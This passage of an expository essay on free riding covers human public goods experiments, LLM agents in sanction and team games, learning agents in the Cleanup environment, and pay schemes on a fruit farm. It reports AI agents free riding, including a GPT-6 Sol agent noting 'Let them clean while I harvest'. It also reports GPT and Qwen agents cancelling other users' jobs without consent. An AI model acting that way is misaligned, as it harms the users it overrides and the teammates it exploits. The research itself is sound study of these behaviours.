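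Sabin and colleagues argue that learning cannot explain this, because groups with years of experience still recovered at each restart and then declined again. Their evidence is strong for that setting, but the incentives differ from those in the standard game. A borrower may gain by paying if the payment keeps credit available to the group, so one who stops has not necessarily learned a better strategy. Learning probably explains much of the decline in short laboratory games where giving always loses money, while fading motivation may matter more over months and years. Programs do not lose motivation, so the laboratory result is the closer parallel for them.

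### What punishment changes and what it costs

In experiments that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. This kept contributions from declining. Players used the option even though a selfish player in the last round has no reason to pay for it.

Punishing typically costs one token for every three that the target loses. In the four-player example, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 that contributing would bring. If the other three players spend two tokens each on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, which is less than contributing would have earned. But the punishment destroys 24 tokens, six from the punishers and 18 from the target. A reformed free rider who contributes everything adds only 12 tokens per round to the group's total earnings, so the group needs two rounds of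 full contributions to recover the loss. It benefits most when the threat of punishment is enough. Each punisher would also prefer to leave the punishing to the other two, which creates a second free-rider problem.

Criticizing other players costs less money than punishing them, but the effect of criticism seems to fade. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* argues that people respond to disapproval at first because it might have consequences, but learn to ignore it if it has none.

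### Language models that can choose a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people could choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven language-model agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

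The agents saw their own recent history and everyone's past choices, but their labels changed every round, so they could not build reputations. The instructions did not specify a goal. With no punishment, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if all seven contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Mean earnings per round | Choices of the sanctioning group |
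|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the earlier experiment | 18.3 | not given | 92.9% in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 36.95 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 41.47 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 43.71 | 42.9% |
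| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 28.0% |

The last five rows are OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They all contributed less on average than the four conventional models. Contributions by o1-mini declined to zero, while those by o3-mini at low and medium reasoning stayed near 10. The models in the other two reasoning rows alternated between giving and free riding. All the conventional models became more cooperative.

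Higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings. With high reasoning, o3-mini contributed more than the other reasoning models but earned less than 40, the amount it would have earned if nobody had done anything. Its contributions alone should have brought average earnings to about 47.5, so sanctions presumably consumed the missing 10 or so tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o used no punishment and had the highest earnings with only moderate contributions. Every model used rewards more than punishment, whereas people in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Rewards don't reduce the group's total earnings because they only move tokens from one agent to another.

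Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning only once, which weakens these comparisons. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so something else about its training could explain part of the difference.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning and conventional models from four companies in a one-round public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in every trial, but its reasoning version contributed in only two. DeepSeek's conventional model contributed in 23% of trials and its reasoning model in none. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed little between modes, contributing in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it.

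They also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, which kept the model constant. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o generated the steps from the original instructions, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. In at least some trials, the procedure may therefore have introduced the selfish goal that lowered contributions.

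Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o reduced its contributions over time. A few free riders can lower the effort of agents that start out willing to contribute.

### Whether reasoning still makes a difference

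These models are now old, and work from 2026 does not show the same consistent gap. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including a three-player public goods game in which each contributed token returns half a token to its contributor. The newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash in both modes and a conventional version of Alibaba's Qwen3, almost always chose the selfish option, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, though it contributed in just 20% or so of public goods decisions.

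A likely explanation is that Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal. An agent told to do this is following its instructions when it keeps its tokens. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials in Li and Shirado's game, where the private return per token was also a half. The instruction could explain much of the drop, but so could the step-by-step reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use.

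The researchers also changed the game to make cooperation worthwhile, and reported the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The average over the four games was 0.07 with no changes, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could delegate their decisions to a mediator whose rules were public, and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts about payments. Showing players their new partners' past behaviour raised the average only to between 0.23 and 0.32. The agents kept their selfish instructions throughout, so low contributions in the basic game don't mean these models are unable to cooperate.

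Cooperation also depends heavily on who trained the model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is similar to a two-player public goods game, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or use of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, a far smaller gap than Li and Shirado found for Gemini 2.0. Over successive generations, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's.

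In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) measured how far the choices of 41 models with downloadable weights were from the best outcome for the group, on a scale where 1 is the selfish equilibrium. Across six games, reasoning versions were about 0.02 further from the best outcome, with an interval from 0.07 closer to 0.11 further. Asking models to reason step by step made no detectable difference, but asking them to think about what the other players believed moved them slightly closer to the best outcome.

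Several models from 2024 and early 2025 did show the gap, but it is not a general feature of reasoning models. A developer therefore cannot assume that switching off reasoning will make a team of agents share the work. The instructions and the specific model seem to matter more. This is still somewhat uncertain, because none of these three studies repeated Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' sanctions game with current reasoning models.

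### Agents that adapt without training on the payoffs

Before each choice in these experiments, the experimenter's program puts a record of earlier rounds into the language model's prompt. The model can respond to that record, but unlike a Q-learner or a policy-gradient learner, it is not trained on the payoffs, and its parameters stay the same. Steady contributions from a language model therefore do not show that an agent trained on the same payoffs would keep contributing.

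Contributions by fixed models often don't decline. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the standard four-player game to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Human contributions fell over ten rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models also kept contributing in the final round, even though the instructions had announced it. Some newer models react to the end of a game. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten.

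Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer models on a game with a group target. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability p. Reaching the target costs each player 20 units if they contribute equally, so the group benefits from reaching it only if p is above one half. When p is zero, any contribution is a loss.

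Four of the five models contributed about the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the equal share at high risk, and only after the instructions said that only its own payoff mattered. Several other models correctly identified which strategy paid more but hardly changed their contributions, much like Fable 5 in Malenfant's game. A model's ability to calculate the best choice is therefore weak evidence that it will make that choice.

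Models can adapt a great deal to what they see others do. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents from 18 models divided ten points between themselves and two others. Without any history, agents from most of the OpenAI models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. After a history of ten rounds in which agents had given points to one another, they kept no more than 2.8. Giving had not reduced the giver's own points in those earlier rounds, so the agents appear to have copied the generosity without considering that it now did. Both this result and GPT-4o's decline when it played with o1 look more like conditional cooperation than learning from payoffs.

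Free riding can still spread among models that never train on the game, because users may replace agents that earn little. Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated this process in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They asked three models to write strategies for several games, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions, and turned the strategies into programs. In a population of 512 simulated users, users tended to copy the combinations of model and instruction that earned more. Selfish strategies came to dominate in larger groups, and total earnings fell. Larger groups also weaken the incentive to give. Willis and colleagues' public goods game multiplies contributions by 2, so a contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to its owner in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

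Whether selection favours the agent that gives least can depend on which agents it is compared with. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a player who contributes less than the others in a group always earns more than they do on average, unless catastrophe is certain. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, it favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. This is probably because low contributors in the larger population often end up in groups that miss the target, which lowers their average earnings. Ranking agents against their own teammates therefore rewards free riding more than comparing them across many teams, so a company's choice between the two could affect how much its agents contribute.

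### From games to working teams

A developer may want to know whether models behave in real work as they do in these games. Kumar and colleagues put their open-weight models into teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports. The tasks included detecting faulty sensor readings and finding biomarkers in clinical data, and each had a known answer. Four teams of two or three specialised agents worked in sequence and shared a budget.

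Models that coordinated well in the games and invested in joint production wrote better reports, which were more accurate and more complete. The association held after Kumar and colleagues controlled for general ability, and the games typically ran 67 times faster than the team tasks, so they are a useful first screen. Two games stand out as predictors, one in which the weakest effort determines everyone's payoff and one in which the members' contributions multiply. Giving in the standard public goods game may be a poorer guide, since almost every model was far from the best outcome there. The finding is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that training a model to give more in a game would improve its work in a team.

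*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies current models in settings where each agent works for a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs, but the overnight computing budget is too small to run every job. Some jobs matter more than others, so the agents need to agree on priorities. The score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best achievable. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another scored 30%, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for all the users scored 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams scored 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams scored 2%.

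The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not account for the whole drop.

This resembles free riding, but an agent that never acts gets nothing for its user, because that user's jobs do not run. Working out whose jobs should come first would benefit everyone, but no agent was responsible for it. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, and the Claude teams improved at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. In a related task, four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the possible value, and about 97% when every agent knew the order of priority, with or without a leader. Neither change altered what the agents stood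 to gain, which suggests that coordination was a larger problem than incentives.

Leaving other agents' jobs alone did not guarantee a good result either, since a team that does so can still waste most of its budget. Opus 5 never cancelled or shrank another agent's jobs without consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, though the users whose jobs were cancelled would probably object.

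Communication does not always help a team of agents. In a clinic with a full calendar, each agent had to book an urgent patient by moving a routine appointment, then rebook the displaced patient. Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when agents could message one another and 81.0% when they could not. Agents often had the facts they needed but offered a later date or another alternative. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios. A single Opus 5 agent that handled every patient without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time.

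## Learning agents that must clean a shared river

Players in a public goods game contribute by naming a number, but agents in Cleanup, a simulated world for testing learning programs, must discover how to contribute and then keep doing the work. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, placed five agents on a grid with an apple orchard in one part and a river in another. An agent earns 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and once it covers 40% of the river, no apples grow. Every episode starts just past that point, so the agents earn nothing until at least one of them cleans the river.

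An agent removes waste by firing a beam at it from close range. Firing the beam doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this version, but the agent can't eat apples while it is at the river, so cleaning means giving up apples. The benefit goes to whoever eats the apples that grow later. Agents can also fine one another, giving up 1 to take 50 from the target.

Cleanup is a sequential social dilemma, a game in which cooperating and free riding each consist of many small actions over time. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. But an agent earns more by free riding than by cooperating when few others cooperate (which researchers call fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The ordinary public goods game has both fear and greed, since contributing always loses money. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, measured the payoffs in a harder version of Cleanup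 and found only greed. If nobody else cleans, an agent earns more by cleaning and eating some of the resulting apples than by waiting in an empty orchard. Among selfish agents, some should therefore clean, but too few, and each would prefer that another agent did it.

### Why independent learners stop cleaning

Suppose removing one piece of waste adds one apple to the later harvest, all five agents are equally likely to eat that apple, and the cleaner could have eaten 0.3 apples in the time spent cleaning. The group gains 0.7 apples overall. The cleaner gets back 0.2 on average and so loses 0.1, which gives each agent the ordinary incentive to free ride.

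A learner also has to discover that cleaning helps. The extra apple appears later and in a different place, and by then all five agents have done many other things. If it appears 100 steps later and the learner discounts rewards by 1% per step, the cleaner's 0.2 shrinks to 0.07, while eating an apple brings 1 immediately. So an agent might fail to learn to clean even if it were going to eat every apple itself.

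Hughes and colleagues first trained each agent on its own apples, using a policy-gradient method with a neural network, and the groups failed to find a good outcome. They then added a dislike of unequal outcomes, which economists had proposed to explain human behaviour. With N agents, agent i's reward becomes

rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Since agents eat at different moments, the comparison uses running totals that fade over time. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At that level of guilt, an agent whose running total is 10 ahead of everyone else's loses 0.5 on every step until the gap narrows.

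In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected far more apples. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt penalty, because it lets the others eat more. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, which suggests that guilt helped partly by giving the agents a timely signal. Free riders can exploit guilty agents, so nearly the whole group has to have the term. Envy did not help in Cleanup. It can lead agents to fine free riders, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

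### How much of the reward to pool

A simpler remedy is to pay each agent partly for what the others eat. In the example above, cleaning changes the cleaner's own harvest by −0.1 and the average harvest by 0.7/5 = 0.14. If an agent's reward puts weight s on its own apples and 1 − s on the average, cleaning pays when

−0.1s + 0.14(1 − s) > 0,

or when s is below about 0.58. The group doesn't have to pool everything to make this piece of cleaning worthwhile. More pooling helps when the benefit of cleaning is smaller, for example when the river is already nearly clean.

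Full pooling removes the incentive to free ride, because all the agents receive the same reward, whoever does the cleaning. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents with a policy-gradient method. They divided the agents in four ways and gave each agent the average reward of its team. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one fully pooled team of six, which suggests that incentives are not the only problem. Six independent agents did worst, and in a typical run five of them ate apples while one cleaned.

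Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then mixed the three kinds of reward. Agent i receives

ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its team's average) + ω × (everyone's average),

where the three weights add up to 1. They kept the three teams of two and tried all 21 mixtures in steps of 0.2, with eight runs of each. Every mixture hands out exactly as much reward as the agents collect in apples, so the average rewards are directly comparable.

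| Weights on self, team, everyone | Share of its own apple an agent keeps | Average reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 230.3 | four clean, two pick |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 305.5 | two clean, four pick |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 299.4 | two clean, four pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 249.8 | fewer than two full-time cleaners |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | lowest of the 21 | not given |

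The agents cleaned too little when too little reward was pooled and too much when all of it was. Under full pooling, two pickers could not gather all the apples that the cleaner river made possible. In typical runs, those two collected just over 700 apples each, while four pickers collected about 600 each under the best mixture. Four pickers at that rate would bring the average across all agents to 400, well above the reported 305.5, so some of the other runs presumably went much worse.

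The best mixtures also divide the reward differently. If each picker collects 600 apples, a cleaner receives 320 and a picker 440 when the weights are 0.2 on self and 0.8 on everyone. When the 0.8 goes to the team instead, a cleaner receives 240 and its partner 360, while both members of the third team, which does no cleaning, receive 600. One team can therefore free ride on the other two even though the total harvest is nearly the same.

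Sharing rewards within teams can also encourage cooperation between teams. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents in five teams of six learned to cooperate even with outsiders when cooperating reduced an agent's own reward by 1 and gave the other player 5. When the other player gained only 2, they defected against outsiders. Cooperating with an outsider loses reward in a single round, so the agents that cooperated departed from the one-round equilibrium. But Radke and colleagues paired the agents repeatedly, and cooperation may have increased their later rewards by influencing what the outsiders learned.

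### Why full pooling can fail

Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward. When six agents fully pool their rewards, each gains a sixth of a point from every apple, no matter which agent eats it. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, an agent gains 0.33 from an apple it eats and 0.13 from one another agent eats. An agent that cleans more than necessary can then learn more easily that it should pick apples.

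Coordination failure is another possible explanation. If two cleaners had to move to the orchard together before the harvest improved, neither would gain by moving alone. An experimenter could test this by moving one cleaner in a trained group to the orchard and measuring the harvest. If the harvest rises, the agents had missed an improvement that one of them could have made alone, which points to credit assignment instead.

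Radke's group tested the credit-assignment explanation more directly in a much simpler game. Visiting one location makes a reward available at another, and two other locations are useless. A single Q-learner reached 25.2% of the best possible reward, while a pair that shared rewards reached 66.5%. The single learner kept everything it earned and had no partner to exploit, so free riding cannot explain its low score. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, argue that teammates help at first because an agent doing the preparatory work earns something whenever a teammate collects a reward. In a very large team, however, one agent's actions hardly change the shared average. They prove that the information in the team reward falls to zero as the team grows without limit.

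In Cleanup with a single team, reward was highest for teams of two and four, in which half the agents cleaned and half picked, and fell for larger teams. The decline alone does not show a learning problem, because a fixed orchard gives each member of a larger team fewer apples anyway. But the larger teams also behaved more randomly, and in a team of six, two of the three cleaners worked on the same stretch of river. Comparing six agents in different teams gives stronger evidence, because the number of agents and the orchard stayed the same.

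A developer could therefore start with small teams, or with mostly shared rewards and a modest weight on each agent's own reward. The best weights probably depend on the task, since two cleaners happen to be enough for six agents in this one. Giving every agent the whole team score can also make training fail in other ways, such as by producing lazy agents.

### Contracts that pay for cleaning

Agents can also pay each other for the work. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before play begins, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. An agent then earns a fixed payment between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents fund it equally. The contract changes only the agents' rewards, so they can still act however they like.

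In the five-agent example, a payment of 0.2 turns the cleaner's loss of 0.1 into a gain of 0.1. The other four agents each pay 0.05 and expect 0.2 from the extra apple, so they gain too. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule out this arrangement because the payment depends on who cleaned, not only on the total harvest. The payment also arrives as soon as the waste disappears, so the cleaner doesn't have to learn from apples that grow much later.

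Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish play leads to the efficient outcome if all agents can see the full state of the game, one agent makes the proposals, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Their equilibrium concept is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because it requires agents to choose well from every possible state. Voluntary gifts cannot achieve the same result, because an agent that has already benefited has no reason to give.

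The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. Ordinary training with contracts fell short in Cleanup with four and eight agents, probably because the proposer chose contracts before anyone had learned how to respond to them. A two-stage method worked better. The agents spent nine tenths of their training under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. In Cleanup, this at least matched a single program that controlled every agent and was trained to maximise their total reward. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes such a program hard to train.

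In the theoretical solution, the proposer takes the whole gain and leaves the others no better off than if they had refused. Allowing several agents to propose can make the outcome inefficient. Christoffersen and colleagues also wrote the form of the contract by hand, knowing that waste was the problem. Agents that check each other's work would need an equally reliable measure of useful checking. For example, a payment per reported error might produce more reports without improving the checking.

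### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer training methods have not removed the basic problem. *SocialJax* (2025), a faster-running collection of such games that includes Cleanup, reports that agents mostly behaved selfishly when each learned from its own reward, and earned higher total rewards when they shared a common one.

A high total reward can also depend on one agent doing most of the work that earns no direct reward. In four-agent experiments in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), training on the collective reward led one agent to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. Adjusting the learning updates when individual and collective interests conflicted improved the worst-off agent's result. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gave agents a built-in motive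 to seek a good reputation, and they cooperated much as people did in a similar game. But cooperation collapsed among both people and agents when players were anonymous, so this remedy depends on agents recognising one another.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote a single program to control ten agents in a version of Cleanup where each cleaning shot reduces the agent's reward by 1. A coding agent improved the prompts, feedback and tools given to the program-writing model. The group's total reward per step rose from 1.93 to 3.20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.86 to 3.12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting programs assigned some agents to clean permanently, and the worst-off agent finished about 200 points below zero.

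When Gallego told the coding agent to maximise the worst-off agent's reward instead, the coding agent usually introduced a rota. With Gemini, the worst-off agent then earned 290 over 1,000 steps, and the total reward per step barely fell, to 3.16. With Sonnet, the figures were 179 and 2.57. In one case, a rival method that changed only the prompt aimed for fairness but produced a program under which every agent cleaned and none ate, at a loss of 2.87 per step. One program controls all ten agents and sees the whole map, so Gallego's results show how well a planner can share out the work, but not whether separate selfish learners would stick to the rota.

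Guo and colleagues tested language models that make their own decisions, in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and had to work out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. The agents could not talk to each other and did not update their parameters, but each carried written notes from one trial to the next.

For seven of the eight models, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on. This can be useful specialisation, and teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their rewards high. But teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks more like free riding. One GPT-6 Sol agent ate 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without removing any waste, and wrote "Let them clean while I harvest"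 in its notes. By step 116 of the third trial, it could see no apples, and all four teammates were in the orchard too. Each agent sees only its own rewards, so it can easily credit a good harvest to its own picking and overlook the cleaning that made the harvest possible.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus 5.5 team. The experiment used only three maps, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

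Opus 5.5 behaved differently in a companion game in which apples grow back only if agents leave some on the trees. It limited its eating when playing with its own copies, but in the mixed team it soon began eating as fast as it could. Self-interest could explain both choices. When nobody else cleans the river, an agent can still gain by cleaning it, whereas in the companion game free riding earned an agent more reward than cooperating, however many of the others cooperated.

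## Fruit pickers paid from a fixed wage pool

A fixed pool, unlike a shared harvest, gives workers a reason to slow down together. The British fruit farm that later tried team rankings and prizes paid its pickers from such a pool for half of the 2002 season, then switched to piece rates. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004) used the farm's records to compare the two schemes in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*.

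Under the first scheme, the rate per kilogram for each field and day was (w + c)/ȳ. Here w is the hourly minimum wage, c is a constant that managers chose at the start of the season, and ȳ is the average number of kilograms that the field's pickers gathered per hour. A supervisor announced an expected rate in the morning and could revise it at the end of the day, so that the average picker earned w + c per hour. A worker who picked yᵢ kilograms per hour for h hours therefore earned

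h(w + c) × yᵢ/ȳ.

The ratios yᵢ/ȳ for N workers always add up to N, so total pay is Nh(w + c) no matter how much fruit they pick. If everyone doubled their speed, the average would also double, and nobody would earn more. Each worker's share of the pool equals their share of the output, as in the fixed-pool formula.

Suppose 40 people each pick 5 kilograms per hour and one of them speeds up to 6. The average rises to 5.025. The faster worker's pay goes up by 19.4%, while each of the other 39 loses about 0.5%. Their combined losses equal the faster worker's gain.

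### The switch to piece rates

The pickers were students from Eastern and Central Europe who lived on the farm. Bandiera and colleagues followed 142 of them across 22 fields and 108 days. Relative pay applied for the first 54 days and piece rates for the last 54. Under piece rates, the supervisor set the rate per kilogram in advance and could not revise it. Managers announced the change on the day it took effect. All 142 workers picked at least ten times under each scheme, so the study compares the same people before and after the change.

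Average output rose 59%, from 5.01 to 7.98 kilograms per hour. Bandiera and colleagues describe the increase as at least 50%. Their main regressions give increases of 58% to 78% (differences in logarithms of 0.46 to 0.58). Comparing only the ten days on either side of the switch gives an increase of 47%.

This is a large effect, given that both schemes reward speed. *Field Experiments with Firms* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2011) describes an experiment in which Canadian tree planters' productivity rose by only 20% when they moved from a fixed wage, which does not reward speed, to piece rates.

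Average daily pay stayed about the same despite the extra work because the rate per kilogram fell at the switch, but the top third of workers earned more. The farm needed fewer people to pick the same amount of fruit and moved the others to different tasks. If the pickers had been holding back together in the first half of the season, the farm had been paying more in wages than it needed to for the same fruit.

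Workers might also have picked faster by taking less care. They had to sort the fruit into first class, for supermarkets, and second class, for markets, and the farm could not trace sorting mistakes to individual workers. Bandiera and colleagues matched packing-house records to 67 combinations of field and day. Under relative pay, the second-class fruit in first-class containers equalled 15% of the fruit that pickers had labelled second class. Under piece rates the figure was 12%, and the difference was not statistically significant. These data cover only sorting, but they provide no evidence that workers gained speed by taking less care.

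### Why self-interest alone cannot explain the gap

A selfish worker has one small reason to pick more slowly under relative pay, because their own output counts toward the average. To see how much this matters, suppose all N workers are alike and picking at speed e imposes a burden of θe²/2. Average hourly pay on the farm was roughly the same under both schemes, so set it to 1 in each, and let φ′(1) be the marginal value of pay at that level.

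Under piece rates, the rate per kilogram is 1/e, so a little more speed brings a benefit of φ′(1)/e and adds θe to the burden. The two are equal when

e = √(φ′(1)/θ).

Under relative pay, the same increase in speed also raises the average, which cancels 1/N of the gain. The benefit becomes (1 − 1/N)φ′(1)/e, and effort falls to √(1 − 1/N) times its level under piece rates. With about 40 pickers in a field, selfish workers should have picked only 1.3% more slowly than under piece rates, but the real pickers were 37% slower.

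Now suppose each worker also gives some weight π to each co-worker's pay, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means valuing it as much as their own. Whatever a worker gains by speeding up, the others lose, so the benefit shrinks by a further factor of 1 − π. The ratio of effort under relative pay to effort under piece rates is then

√((1 − π)(1 − 1/N)).

Setting this equal to the observed 0.63 gives a π of about 0.6. If π were 1, the workers would pick as little as possible, since picking faster would tire everyone out and earn the group no extra money.

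Bandiera and colleagues made a fuller calculation that allows workers to differ in ability. They used each worker's speed under piece rates to estimate how burdensome picking was for that worker, then calculated what burden would explain the same worker's speed under relative pay, in the first half of the season. If workers are assumed to have ignored their effect on others, the estimated burden is higher under relative pay than under piece rates. If they are assumed to have valued everyone's pay equally, it is lower. A new pay formula should not change how hard it is to pick fruit, so neither assumption fits. The estimates match when workers place an average weight of 0.65 on others' pay, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means valuing it as much as their own. Fewer than 5% of workers have a weight outside that range.

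The calculation infers the weight from the gap in output, so it counts any other reason workers had for going slowly under relative pay, such as fear of retaliation, as concern for co-workers. It would be surprising if concern alone explained the weight, since each worker had some 40 co-workers and hardly knew many of them. Rasul told Chicago Booth, in *Working with Pay Pals*, that workers might fear "being socially ostracized" for working hard, which he called collusion rather than altruism.

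### Friends and visibility

Each worker had named up to five friends on the farm. Under relative pay, a worker who moved from a group with none of these friends to one with all five picked 21% less per hour. The effect was weaker in larger groups, where a fast worker lowers each friend's pay by less. Under piece rates, working with friends had no detectable effect. If friends had slowed each other down by chatting, they should have done so under both schemes.

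*Social Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) studied pickers on piece rates during the 2004 season and again found no average effect of working alongside friends, because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. Workers who were faster than their friends slowed down when they worked together, giving up about 10% of their earnings, while workers with a faster friend sped up by about 10%. Workers seemed to adjust their pace to stay close enough to socialise. Friends can therefore change each other's effort even when one worker's output doesn't affect another's pay, though only under relative pay did they lower output overall.

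Affection for friends is also too weak to explain most of the gap. Suppose each of 40 workers has five friends in the field, values the friends' pay as much as their own and ignores everyone else's. The formula above then becomes √(34/40), which puts effort only 8% below the piece-rate level.

In the published version of the study, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), Bandiera and colleagues report that the farm also grew a crop whose plants made it hard for pickers to see one another. The switch to piece rates did not raise productivity on that crop, so the workers had apparently not been holding back there. Under the earlier pay formula, picking quickly hurt co-workers just as much whether or not they could see who was doing it, so a pure altruist would have slowed down on both crops.

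The result is consistent with conditional goodwill. A picker who is happy to work slowly as long as the others do needs to see them working slowly, just as a picker who fears punishment worries only about being seen. The two crops may also have differed in ways other than visibility. For example, if picking speed depended less on effort in the second crop, a change in pay would have had less effect there even if visibility were the same.

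An experiment with day labourers in India separates the effect of visibility from that of the type of work, because it randomised whether others could find out about a worker's choice. For *Social Norms as a Determinant of Aggregate Labor Supply*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) worked with employers in 183 rural labour markets. According to *A Supply Side Rationale for Wage Floors*, employers offered a day's work at either the prevailing wage or 10% less, making some offers inside the worker's home and others on the street, where neighbours could overhear. Only 1.8% of workers would openly take a job below the prevailing wage, but more would do so in private. Accepting a lower wage is different from picking fast, but in both cases one worker gains at the others' expense.

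### Other explanations for the rise in output

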